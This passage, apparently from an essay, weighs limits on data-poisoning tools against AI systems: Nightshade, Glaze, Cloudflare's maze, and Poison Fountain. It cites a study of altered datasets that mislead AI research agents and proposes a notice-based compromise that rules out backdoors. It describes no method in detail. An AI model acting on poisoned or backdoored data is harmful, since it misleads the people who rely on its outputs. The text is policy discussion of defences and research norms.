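None of these rules would do much to stop the methods from spreading, because researchers have already published them. Restraint by researchers would help more. Gyevnár and colleagues, who tested how altered datasets mislead AI research agents, kept the data off the public internet and behind a password, so anyone who wants it has to contact them. They also say they do not advocate this kind of poisoning under any circumstances. Nightshade's makers could hardly have done the same, because a password would have kept the program from most of the artists who needed it.

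The most workable compromise is probably to let people alter their own work if they give notice, state nothing false, plant no backdoor and post it somewhere nobody else depends on. This would allow Glaze, Cloudflare's maze and declared uses of Nightshade, but not Poison Fountain or Slopinator. Toolmakers could adopt most of these limits without a law. For example, Nightshade could write a notice into each file it treats, but its makers have little reason to add one while developers are free to ignore it.
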